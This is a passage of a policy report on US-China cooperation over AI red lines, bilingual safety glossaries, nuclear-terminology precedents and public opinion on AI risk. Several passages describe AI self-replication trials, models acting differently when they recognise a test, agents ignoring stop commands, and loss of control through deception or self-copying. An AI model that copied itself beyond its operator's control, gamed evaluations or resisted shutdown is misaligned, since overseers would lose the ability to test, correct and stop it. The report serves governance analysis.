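The Venice title resembles Beijing's later description of AI as "an international public good", but it applies the idea to AI *safety*. A government can accept that AI safety is a public good without conceding that it owes anyone chips or models.

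In July 2025 the Shanghai signers wrote that some AI systems already showed a "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", as quoted in Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). They asked for global red lines on AI behaviour that outsiders could verify, and for research into AI that is safe by design.

The London statement of April 2026 does not use the term "red line". Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the text in both languages. The statement deals mainly with terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors who could use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The signers asked governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber ability that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. They wanted a "legal compact" because they did not think voluntary promises were enough, and they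 said the United States and China had a particular responsibility. Loss of control appears only as a later danger. The statement is narrower than the Beijing list but closer to a rule, because it specifies what should happen when a model reaches the threshold.

### What the signatures show about governments

Several Chinese signers have ties to the government. Besides Fu, they include Xue Lan of Tsinghua, an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, explain that academics in China often carry policy ideas to the leadership. But according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, savvy experts avoid contradicting Party guidelines, though they have considerable leeway on questions the leaders have not settled. A Chinese expert's signature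 is therefore fair evidence that Beijing tolerates an idea, but weak evidence that Beijing has adopted it.

According to Logogram, these experts are unlikely to be speaking mainly to reassure foreigners, because many of their warnings come from speeches in Chinese, to Chinese audiences, that nobody promoted abroad. Some of them may still want to be seen as farsighted.

The day after signing the Beijing statement, the scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. That account comes from FAR.AI, a research organisation whose founder signed the statement, and it does not identify the officials. The government's own publications are better evidence. China's global action plan, released the day after the Shanghai meeting ended, did not mention loss of control or weapons. Singer and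 colleagues suspect that the Party supported the scientists' new safety association largely because it wanted to take part in global discussions. But TC260, the standards committee, gave loss of control more prominence that September, so the scientists' concerns may be reaching technical bodies before they reach diplomats.

The American signers are mostly professors, company researchers and people from non-profits. They do not need Washington's approval to sign, so their signatures are almost no evidence of the US government's position.

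### The Global Call and its deadline

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, two civil-society groups, launched a much larger appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. More than 300 prominent signers and 90 organisations now support it, including Yao, Zhang and Xue from China and the Chinese AI company Z.ai. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, also signed.

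Most of the politicians on the list have left office. The list also includes Audrey Tang, identified as Taiwan's Cyber Ambassador, which would make it hard for Chinese diplomats to endorse the appeal as it stands, whatever they think of its content.

The appeal's 300 signers want governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers give examples, such as bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on AI systems that people cannot shut down immediately, but they leave the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats. This made the appeal easier to sign, but signing it did not mean endorsing any particular red line.

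The organisers report that six kinds of danger came up independently at every workshop they held: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. The list is not fully settled, since *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), The Future Society's report from one of the workshops, also has sections on human rights and on AI that controls critical infrastructure.

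By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement. The organisers had demanded it, but their own plan for the year aimed only for a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement from a group of willing countries. They name Britain, India, Brazil and Japan among the governments represented at their workshops, but not China or the United States. They also count Premier Li Qiang and Vice-President Vance among leaders who support binding international guardrails. Vance's inclusion is surprising, given his administration's rejection of global AI governance.

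UN officials have been more receptive. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for international red lines in September 2026 (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). On 24 November, Secretary-General Guterres asked states to agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). His timetable gives them a year to establish safeguards (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026) and ends almost a year after the campaign's deadline.

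The campaign may still matter to Beijing for reputational reasons. In the DigiChina forum, Xiaomeng Lu says Chinese leaders now have reason to reassure foreign audiences, including people like the Call's signers, especially in countries where Chinese and American companies compete for users.

### What "red line" suggests in each country

The Chinese term 红线 (*hongxian*) often refers to land. Officials have drawn "ecological protection red lines" around roughly 30% of China's land area, where they restrict building and industry. Another red line sets a minimum of 1.8 billion *mu* (120 million hectares) of farmland. Inspectors can compare these limits with satellite images, and local officials who let developers build across them can face punishment. A Chinese regulator may therefore think of a red line as an ordinary administrative tool with a measured boundary and somebody responsible for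 it, both of which AI red lines also need.

In diplomacy, a "red line" is a warning. When Xi met Biden in Lima in November 2024, he listed four that the United States must not challenge: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and China's right to development. Sun Chenghao, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, also uses the term for a limit both leaders accepted, calling their nuclear statement from that meeting "a clear red line". Of Xi's four, the right to development is the most awkward for AI talks, because Beijing sees American chip controls as an attack on it.

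Chinese advisers have also asked for AI red lines that have little to do with catastrophe. Ji reports in *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government 'red lines'* that advisers at the Boao Forum in March 2026 wanted the government to set limits because of threats to jobs and data security.

Official Chinese texts often use a related term, 底线 (*dixian*), or "bottom line", which is a minimum that people must not fall below, whereas a red line marks something they must not do. In its official English version, the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* asks countries to "secure the bottom line of security". To an American, "bottom line" means a company's profit or the main point of an argument. "Minimum safety requirements" would be clearer, and Guterres's "baselines" is close to the Chinese idea.

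Many Americans associate "red line" with a threat that a president did not carry out. In August 2012 President Barack Obama said that the use of chemical weapons in Syria would cross a red line. A year later a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Obama prepared strikes but instead accepted a deal in which Syria promised to give up its chemical weapons. His critics have since cited the episode as proof that making a threat and not carrying it out is worse than making no threat.

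The phrase took on another meaning in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to remove two restrictions from a $200 million contract with the Department of War. The restrictions ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* reports that more than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees asked their own companies to hold to the same limits. Because a company set these limits and the US government opposed them, officials in Washington may now associate the phrase with a contractor's defiance.

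"Threshold" has none of this history. The London signers used it in English, and their official Chinese text uses 阈值 (*yuzhi*), a technical term with the same meaning. "Threshold" would suit an official text better than "red line", but a campaign would struggle to rally people with it.

### Making one line checkable

The first Beijing red line concerns AI that copies or improves itself. To enforce it, negotiators would need to define that behavior, set a threshold for what counts as a violation, choose a test to detect one, and agree on the consequence.

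Copying is hard to define because cloud software routinely starts extra copies of a model when more customers log on, and nobody approves each one. The dangerous copies are those that run outside the operator's control. Improvement is even harder to define because engineers already use AI to write the code that trains new models. Under the signers' phrase "explicit human approval and assistance", it is unclear whether a manager who approves a research programme in January has also approved a model that an AI agent trains in June.

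The threshold for self-replication depends on whether the rule forbids the ability or the act. In December 2024, Pan Xudong and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two open models had made working copies of themselves, one from Meta in 50% of trials and one from Alibaba in 90%. They concluded that the models had crossed the red line, but they had told the models to copy themselves and given them the means to do it. A ban on the ability would cover those two fairly weak models and probably most of their successors. Neither model would have broken a ban on the act, because people had asked for the copies. A useful rule has to fall somewhere between the two, such as a ban on models that can copy themselves despite barriers meant to prevent it.

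The table sketches such a rule. Its figures are only illustrative.

| Part | Draft wording | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The system starts a working copy of itself, or of a model it has trained, on a computer its operator has not authorised | Operators could authorise too much |
| Threshold | It succeeds at least once in 100 attempts to get out of a secured test network | Evaluators must agree on how secure the network is |
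| Test | Outside evaluators run the attempts before release, and the operator keeps records afterwards | A model may behave differently if it recognises the test |
| Consequence | The developer delays release, and its government informs the other within 72 hours | Each government must act against its own leading companies |

This draft does not cover a model that improves itself on its developer's own computers. That would need a separate red line, perhaps a requirement that a named person approve every training run above a set size. An inspector could check that the person had signed, but would find it harder to tell whether they understood what they were approving.

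### How two laboratories set thresholds

Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed yellow and red lines for AI in 2024, with yellow as the warning. His laboratory and Concordia AI used this idea in a framework they published a year later. According to Concordia AI, the framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. The laboratory then tested 18 models against these lines and found that none crossed a red line, but some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication.

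OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has two levels, "High" and "Critical". In the April 2025 version, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyberattack abilities until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

The two laboratories treat self-copying and self-improvement differently. The Shanghai framework has lines for both, while OpenAI's 2025 version sets thresholds for self-improvement but leaves self-replication as a subject for research. One sign of OpenAI's highest level, Critical, is AI that achieves a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. This threshold is based on speed, while the Beijing signers were concerned with approval.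 A model that met OpenAI's threshold with a manager's consent at every step would not cross the Beijing line, but a model that copied itself once onto a stranger's server would cross it without reaching the Critical level.

The Shanghai framework and OpenAI's policy also differ in whom they bind. The framework is a guideline for developers in general, so no company has to stop when a model crosses a line. The policy commits OpenAI to specific steps, but OpenAI wrote it and can change it.

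### Would red lines hold?

Critics can fairly call the red lines vague, since every item on the Beijing list leaves something important undefined. The Global Call's organisers want specialists in each field to fill in the details. They point to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which began listing possible misuses of AI in March 2026. This is a good answer for chemical weapons, which already have an experienced agency, but no such agency exists for AI that copies itself.

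People can also treat a limit as permission to go right up to it. A developer that knows the exact score at which it must stop has a reason to train a model that scores just below it. The Venice signers' early-warning thresholds reduce this problem, because testing becomes more demanding well before the red line. But a company could still aim to stay just under the early-warning threshold, or avoid tests that might reveal too much.

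Verification is a more serious difficulty. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues that rivals do not have to trust each other first, since Cold War arms control relied on satellites and inspections. For AI, Dong suggests repeatable tests by third parties and tamper-evident records of what a model did. Cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model's weights or data. But Dong admits that models are opaque and change quickly, so one certificate would prove little and checks would have to continue after release. The Venice signers also proposed checks built into AI chips. Beijing would probably resist these in American chips, since Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors in its products.

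American institutions write most of the standards for advanced models, and Dong also objects that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have "quietly doubled as tools of industrial policy" that shield some companies and make export controls look respectable. Many Chinese officials are likely to share this objection. It is reasonable as a complaint about who gets access to American models but weaker as a complaint about the terms, because Chinese scientists signed the Venice statement, which uses both safety cases and thresholds. Dong proposes that both countries design the tests together, which would also address the objection.

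The hardest objection to answer is that red lines restrain only those who keep to them. The Global Call's organisers note that inspectors have overseen the destruction of all *declared* chemical weapons, more than 72,000 tonnes. But Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under the 2013 deal, and UN-backed investigators found that its government used sarin again in 2017. Companies have the same worry about their competitors. OpenAI's 2025 policy allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

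How much this matters depends on what a country would gain by cheating. A government gains little from AI that copies itself onto computers nobody controls, and its own networks could be among the first damaged. But AI that improves itself could speed up research and give the cheater a real advantage. The Beijing signers put both into one red line, but negotiators would do better to separate them and start with copying.

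## Glossaries written side by side

Many of the red lines depend on words that their signers left undefined. Since 2023, a group of American and Chinese experts has been trying to define AI and security terms one at a time. They belong to a Track 2 dialogue begun in October 2019 by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (Tsinghua CISS). The dialogue had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao and colleagues.

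The members speak only for themselves, but several know their governments well. Colin Kahl, who led the American team when the first glossaries came out, had been Biden's under secretary of defense for policy. The 14 members of the Chinese glossary group included two professors from the National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels.

### From one glossary to two

In September 2023 the teams discussed 25 terms that appeared on both sides' lists and at first planned to release a joint glossary, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023). By February 2024, when they met in Munich to discuss the first six terms, they had changed their approach. The Brookings Institution's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that they compared definitions each government's agencies had already published, rather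 than looking for a "lowest common denominator." In August 2024 each team released its own glossary, covering much the same terms in much the same order.

Because the teams wrote separately, neither had to approve the other's wording. A single text would also have tempted them to choose words broad enough for both, hiding the disagreements they wanted to find. Dong Ting, who joined the terminology group in 2023, said the work was "about understanding why we define things differently" (quoted in Xu, 2025, *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*).

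The result is easy to misdescribe. Xu's China Daily article calls it a "shared glossary", and Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps pay for the dialogue, called it a "common glossary" at a public event in January 2025. Anyone who trusts these descriptions and reads only one of the two texts will mistake one team's definition for an agreed one.

The Brookings Institution's *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a transcript of that event, describes two other methods the teams used. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on the ways AI can fail. Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue, explained that if each country believes the other doesn't know about these failures and takes no precautions, each has a reason to cut corners. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, also wrote crisis scenarios in which nobody could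 tell whether the faulty system was American or Chinese. This let the experts discuss an accident without defending their own country.

The teams then proposed 20 risk terms in Munich in February 2025, and each team defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Both teams published their definitions that March. On 20 January 2026, Tsinghua CISS released a separate report on loss of control, and the American team added one term the same day, presumably also "loss of control".

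### Four terms compared

The table shortens definitions from the Brookings Institution's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) and Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). The Chinese definition of loss of control comes from the 2026 report.

| Term | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed, conscious decisions, know enough to ensure an attack is lawful, and have proper training and a tested weapon | People confirm critical steps, such as verifying the target and carrying out the strike |
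| Controllability | People can understand, regulate and manage how a system decides and what it produces | People can direct, supervise, suspend or end what a system does, and remain responsible for it |
| Loss of control | People cannot direct or oversee a system, for instance because it deceives them or copies itself | A system does not do what people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |
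| Autonomous weapon | Once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator | No single definition, but an argument for banning some such weapons and regulating the rest |

**Meaningful human control.** Both teams want a person to decide on the use of force, and neither takes its definition from its own government. The Americans took theirs from a 2015 primer by the defence scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, and the Chinese team noted that the phrase is not an official military term. The American definition is mainly about the quality of the decision, while the Chinese one is about its timing. An officer who approves every target after a two-second glance would meet the Chinese definition but probably not the American one. A commander who studies an area carefully and then launches a drone that loses its radio link could meet the American definition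 but not the Chinese one, since nobody can confirm the strike.

This gap comes from doctrine, not translation. The American wording fits the Pentagon's preference for judgment before launch, while the Chinese wording keeps a person involved until the attack. The Chinese wording doesn't mean that the Chinese military would give up drones that work under jamming, because the experts were giving their own understanding of a scholarly term.

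**Controllability.** The two sides differ mostly in wording. The Americans use "controllability" for understanding and managing a system and "governability", a Pentagon term, for being able to switch it off. The Chinese experts put both under controllability, treat it as another name for human control, and add that people must be accountable. An American using these definitions could therefore call a system controllable before anyone had checked whether it could be switched off. Two negotiators who knew about the difference could resolve it quickly. The Chinese entry also doesn't mention foreign suppliers, which should reassure Americans who remember "secure and controllable" from the bank rules.

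**Loss of control.** The second half of the Chinese definition is close to the American one, but the first half is much broader. A delivery robot that keeps going to the wrong address is not doing what people intended, even if anyone can switch it off. It would count as a loss of control for the Chinese experts but not for the Americans. Li Qiang, the law professor who wrote the Tsinghua CISS report, traces the breadth to ordinary Chinese, in which 失控 (*shikong*) can mean either that a thing has stopped working as it should or that people have lost control of it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found that definitions vary widely even among Western sources.

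Li also suggests borrowing two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it organises, coordinates or plans the group's military actions as well as funding or equipping it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. If a military planned an operation for an AI agent, and the agent broke into a hospital network without orders, the military would have had overall control but not effective control. These tests help determine whether a state is legally responsible, so a government could prefer whichever one suited its national interest. A government whose agent had done the damage would probably favour effective control.

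**Autonomous weapon.** The wording of these entries already shows national interests. The American entry copies the Pentagon's definition. The Chinese entry explains what autonomy is for, then gives a negotiating position where a reader would expect a definition. It quotes China's 2022 paper for the UN weapons talks, including the paper's warning that general bans may undermine countries' legitimate defence.

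The Chinese team also retranslated part of that paper. In the official English version, people must be able to suspend an "acceptable" weapon at any time, but in the glossary the weapon must "allow human intervention at any time". The glossary's wording introduces a small ambiguity, because intervening could mean changing a weapon's course without stopping it.

The American experts' definition of catastrophic risk is precise but poor. It covers risks that could permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. They cite a book on Pentagon planning in the 1960s. Twenty percent is about 68 million people in the United States and 280 million in China. An engineered epidemic that killed ten million Americans and left the survivors healthy would not qualify, unless it also wrecked the country's infrastructure. The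 American definition of "existential risk" applies the same percentages to the whole world, but researchers usually use that term for human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

### Two nuclear precedents

The AI experts had earlier glossaries to learn from. In 2006, a committee from the US National Academy of Sciences and one from a Chinese disarmament association decided to write a glossary of nuclear terms. They had been meeting for almost 20 years and still understood some terms differently, even with good interpreters.

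Their book, the National Academies' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary*, came out in 2008 with about 1,000 terms. For most, they paired an English term with a Chinese one. Where a word could mean several things in the other language, they agreed on a definition and printed it in both. If a term had several meanings even within one language, they listed the variants. They gave "nuclear weapon" four definitions, including one from NATO and one from the Russian government, according to Physics Today's *US, China settle on nuclear terms* (2009).

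One of the hardest terms was "assassin's mace" (*shashou jian*). American analysts used it for a supposed Chinese strategy of defeating a stronger enemy with a sudden technological blow, perhaps in a war over Taiwan. Physics Today reports that the Chinese team dismissed the term as American jargon until it learned that former president Jiang Zemin had used it in a speech. The agreed entry defines it as a metal weapon and, metaphorically, a special skill used at a critical moment. The entry leaves out the strategy that had interested the Americans, and the dispute over it remained unsettled.

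The other glossary comes from the governments of the P5, the five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China). At one of their conferences they set up a working group on key nuclear terms, according to a collection of conference texts from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). They also divided up their joint projects, with Britain leading on verification of disarmament, France on transparency and China on the glossary, according to BASIC (2015), a think tank that works on nuclear disarmament. China submitted the finished text for all five in May 2015 (Permanent Mission of China to the United Nations, *Note verbale dated 4 May 2015 from the Permanent Mission of China*, 2015). A P5 (2021) working paper presents a second edition.

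Unlike the AI glossaries, the P5 glossary has government approval, but it gained that approval by concentrating on technical vocabulary such as testing, monitoring and the production of nuclear material. BASIC (2013) had welcomed the project partly because it would make the five states think together about core concepts like nuclear deterrence. The Diplomat's *US-China Strategic Nuclear Terminology* (2016) reports that Li Bin, a Tsinghua professor, found deterrence among the important terms missing from the finished text.

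### "Deterrence" and 威慑

The standard Chinese translation of "deterrence" is 威慑 (*weishe*). In English, deterrence means using a threat to stop somebody from acting. American strategists have a separate word, "compellence", for using a threat to make somebody act. The two characters of 威慑 suggest might and frightening someone into submission, and Chinese military writers have used the word for both kinds of threat. An American who says that new missiles are "only for deterrence" may therefore sound much more aggressive in Chinese.

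A good glossary can help both speakers notice this problem. The 2008 book lists "deterrence" and "compellence" separately, so a Chinese reader can learn that Americans distinguish them. But Li Bin doubts that the distinction always works in practice. According to The Diplomat, he says that deterrence uses nuclear weapons to maintain the status quo and compellence uses them to change it. He says the two can be hard to tell apart because large conflicts grow out of smaller ones.

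The two governments could still disagree about deterrence over Taiwan after reading the glossary. If Washington threatened to respond to a Chinese attack on the island, Americans would call this deterrence because it would preserve the present situation. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and could call the same threat an attempt to force it to accept permanent separation. Both governments would understand the word but disagree about what the status quo is and who has the right to change it, which a definition cannot settle.

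Li Bin found a similar difference in how the two countries judge danger. In his account, Americans call an actor a threat when it has both the ability and the intention to harm the United States, while China treats any potentially dangerous situation as a security challenge. His example was an American nuclear warhead designed to penetrate the ground, which Washington thought posed no threat to China because it was meant for North Korea. China thought the warhead made nuclear use more likely. In the same way, an American who says that a new AI cyber model "isn't aimed at China" may be answering a question about intent when the Chinese listener was asking what the model can do.

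### Who uses the glossaries?

An unofficial glossary can lead to an official one. The National Academies say their 2008 work with Chinese scientists led to the P5 glossary seven years later. This is the organisers' own account, but it is plausible because China led the drafting of the P5 text, and Chinese experts already had a list of terms and practice in defining them. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS said at the January 2025 event that the P5 example had encouraged the AI group.

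Forrest made the bolder claim that publishing the AI glossaries led to the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons. The dates do not support this. Before the official Geneva talks in May 2024, the experts had already agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and the glossaries came out in August. Neither glossary has an entry on nuclear command. Kahl's narrower claim, that the presidents endorsed a principle on which the experts already agreed, is accurate. But Washington had made the same commitment before Lima, so the presidents' endorsement is weak evidence that the dialogue influenced anyone.

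The clearest use of the glossaries so far is in the dialogue itself. The American glossary defines an "out of control AI-powered military crisis", and the Brookings Institution's *Steps toward AI governance* divides such crises into four phases and asks which causes and responses governments should deal with first. A reply published by Tsinghua CISS discusses how to rank them. The experts had moved on from defining a danger to arguing about priorities, which a glossary should make possible.

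There is no clear public evidence that officials use the AI glossaries. The two governments did not define "incident" when they announced their AI channel, and the American glossary does not define it either. The American experts state that none of their definitions is official and that government policy will supersede them, so a Chinese negotiator could not treat the definitions as binding on the United States. Officials may still read the glossaries without citing them. The Chinese text of 2024 has only 26 entries, so a new delegate or interpreter could study both versions in an afternoon and learn which words need a follow-up question.

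Critics complain that glossaries take the place of harder work. The Diplomat notes that some people saw the P5 project as a distraction, although Li Bin and Rose Gottemoeller, then the senior US official for arms control, both thought it necessary. In 2013 BASIC called the project a positive step but found very little evidence of what four years of P5 meetings had achieved. In King's College London's *The P5 Process*, an official of the treaty's review conference counts an updated glossary among the areas of progress at a P5 meeting in 2020. The nuclear powers could therefore cite new definitions as progress while keeping their weapons. The complaint is weaker against the AI glossaries, because they took little effort and neither government has offered them as a substitute for a commitment.

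A definition can also become a way to compete. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) argues that countries and companies promote accounts of AI risk that suit their own interests, and considers this a necessary part of learning about an uncertain technology. Parallel glossaries let readers see when one side has put its policy into a definition, as the Chinese team did with autonomous weapons.

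The teams could make the glossaries more useful by adding test cases. Under "loss of control", for example, each team could say whether its definition covers the delivery robot, an agent that ignores an order to stop, and a model that criminals have stolen. Officials would then see where the definitions lead to different answers and could settle those cases before relying on the term in an agreement.

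## Naming particular dangers instead of principles

Two governments can avoid much of the argument over definitions if they name an event that both want to prevent. "Nobody should use AI to make a biological weapon" needs much less explanation than "AI should be safe and controllable." China and the United States both belong to the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, and the Chinese and English texts of those treaties have equal legal force. Negotiators who borrow the treaties' wording can use terms that both governments have already accepted in both languages.

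The dangers usually proposed for a shared list are weapons made with AI's help, attacks by terrorists and criminals, and flaws in software that both countries run. Neither side would have to endorse the other's idea of safety, but the list would cover only the dangers its drafters thought to include.

### Thirteen people and twelve topics

Kimmel's 2026 poll was designed to find out directly which dangers the two governments could discuss. Seven former US officials, who had taken part in talks under Obama, Trump and Biden, and six Track 2 and AI safety participants scored twelve topics from 1 to 5 on both feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that a government dialogue would make meaningful progress, and value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Some of the topics came from work by Siddiqui and colleagues.

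The former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached some agreement, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more hopeful and also thought the topics more urgent. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, so they differed mainly over whether talks could achieve it.

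Four topics led when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- AI models that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- renewed talks on nuclear risk

Kimmel explains the first three by saying that specialists can discuss them technically and that the two governments' interests generally align. Software flaws are not on the combined list, although the officials thought the topic feasible. Kimmel observes that work on software flaws might benefit from a statement of principles but would require close cooperation.

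If one of the seven officials had scored a topic 4 instead of 2, the group's average would have risen by almost 0.3 points, which might be enough to change the ranking. The participants were Kimmel's contacts or people those contacts recommended, so they may share experiences and opinions. None of the officials came from the Chinese government, so the poll is poor evidence of what Beijing would discuss.

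The gap between the groups is more believable than the order of the topics, because it ran in the same direction on almost every topic. It doesn't show which group is right, since the officials may be too gloomy after years of failed talks on other subjects, and people who run unofficial dialogues have a stake in believing that they work.

### Three categories from a shared report

On the Chinese side, Xiao starts from a similar point and would organise the official talks by the three risk categories of the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio led and more than 100 experts wrote. The last column of the table is a judgement about where talks could stall.

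| Category | What Xiao would discuss | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by non-state actors | Cyberattacks, biological misuse, terrorism, fraud and deepfakes | Who is a terrorist, and what is disinformation |
| Malfunction of advanced AI | Testing before release, incident reports and ways to classify risks | How much to reveal about unreleased models |
| Systemic risks | Protection of children, jobs and education | Little dispute, but little effect on catastrophic risk |

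Xiao sees misuse as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation and systemic risks as probably the least sensitive subject. The chair's statement at the July 2026 conference in Shanghai also called for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorist organisations, extremist groups and transnational criminal networks. An American delegate who raised misuse would therefore be raising a subject that China has already addressed in writing.

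Some of Xiao's proposals on misuse would restrain governments as well as criminals. They include agreeing on categories of infrastructure to protect and writing voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI. These proposals are worth discussing, but officials who expected an easy conversation about terrorists might end up discussing American or Chinese military hacking.

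Naming a danger can also help governments choose delegates. At the mismatched Geneva talks of 2024, the Chinese delegates wanted the United States to lift export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). An agenda item on "AI and dangerous pathogens" would have made it clearer that both sides needed to send biologists.

Sun Chenghao uses the term "co-risk bearers" for countries that share the dangers on such a list. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun divides the shared risks into technical risks, such as loss of control, false output and models that people cannot interpret, and application risks, such as biological misuse, help for terrorists and deepfakes. The term does not imply that one country wins when the other is careful, but "countries that face the same risks" would be clearer in English.

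However, countries that share a risk may be unequally exposed to it. A government that thinks its hospitals are better protected against cyberattacks has less reason to compromise. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but she thinks it will be very difficult for them to take aggressive action together because both also value AI for global competition.

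### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan (2026) responds to this problem in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* by proposing "AI safety in parallel". Each government would make AI safer because its own security requires it, whatever the other did. The two countries would not have to adopt the same measures, and a binding agreement would be welcome but not necessary. Officials and experts would meet to share information about emerging threats and ways to test models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading a human operator.

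Americans cannot simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk very seriously, but the approach does not depend on trust. Sheehan argues that a detailed conversation often shows whether the other side has thought hard about a risk, which helps predict what it might do. Without any information, leaders in both countries will assume that the other country is ignoring safety to win.

Sheehan insists that the talks must not become a bargain in which China does more on safety in exchange for looser American chip controls. Making AI safe takes sustained effort, which a government will not make if it regards safety as a concession. Keeping safety separate from chip controls would also protect the shared vocabulary, because Chinese critics already suspect that American safety language is really about chips.

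The governments need fewer shared terms if they act in parallel. Beijing can keep *anquan* in its regulations and Washington can keep "Super Intelligence" in its orders, as long as engineers describe the tests the same way. For example, "The agent ignored a stop command in 3 of 20 trials" means the same thing under either policy.

This approach's weakness is that national self-interest may favour cutting corners. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind or after their opponent had chosen it, and less likely when they were ahead. If governments behaved similarly, learning that a rival was careful would encourage safe development, but learning that it was ahead would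 discourage it. These patterns come from exploratory analyses of a game, so they are only weak evidence about governments. Sheehan also accepts that parallel safety may not be enough.

### How the public responds to different dangers

No published study appears to have tested the same messages about catastrophic risk, misuse and an AI race on both Chinese and American respondents. The available studies each cover part of the question.

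Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, came closest. In December 2025 they asked people in seven countries the same questions, in translation, including 2,036 people in China and 2,012 in the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals aimed at either "people's safety against AI harms" or innovation, made either governments or companies responsible, and applied either nationally or internationally.

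Across the seven countries, people were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal when its aim was safety rather than innovation. This preference was clear in the United States but weaker in China, where it was not statistically significant in the main analysis (p = 0.072). Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, while Americans had no clear preference. These results fit Sheehan's parallel approach better than a joint treaty. But the experiment varied the purpose of a rule and not the danger it addressed, so respondents did not choose between a warning about terrorists and one about runaway AI.

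An older American experiment did vary the message. In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a 2019 study from a research centre on AI governance, everyone first read that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some people then read one of three short articles:

- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- The race could increase the risk of catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
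- The race could increase the risk of catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Only the article with Musk's warning made much difference. It led to a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The appeal to common humanity had little effect, although it contained a similar warning, so the speaker may have mattered. Because even the comparison group had read about an arms race, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of arms-race language.

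More recent American polls suggest that people will support action on both misuse and loss of control. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates a more cautious path in AI development, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. Eighty-four percent agreed that the risk of losing control of AI was serious and that Congress should make sure somebody addressed it. Statements like this tend to attract agreement, especially when they mention no drawbacks.

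The same poll found 71% support for mandatory safety testing before release, but 59% for federal "national-security testing". Republicans and Democrats supported the safety tests equally, at 72%, but 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported the security version. The word "security" may therefore reduce support among Democrats. But the two questions also described different policies, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

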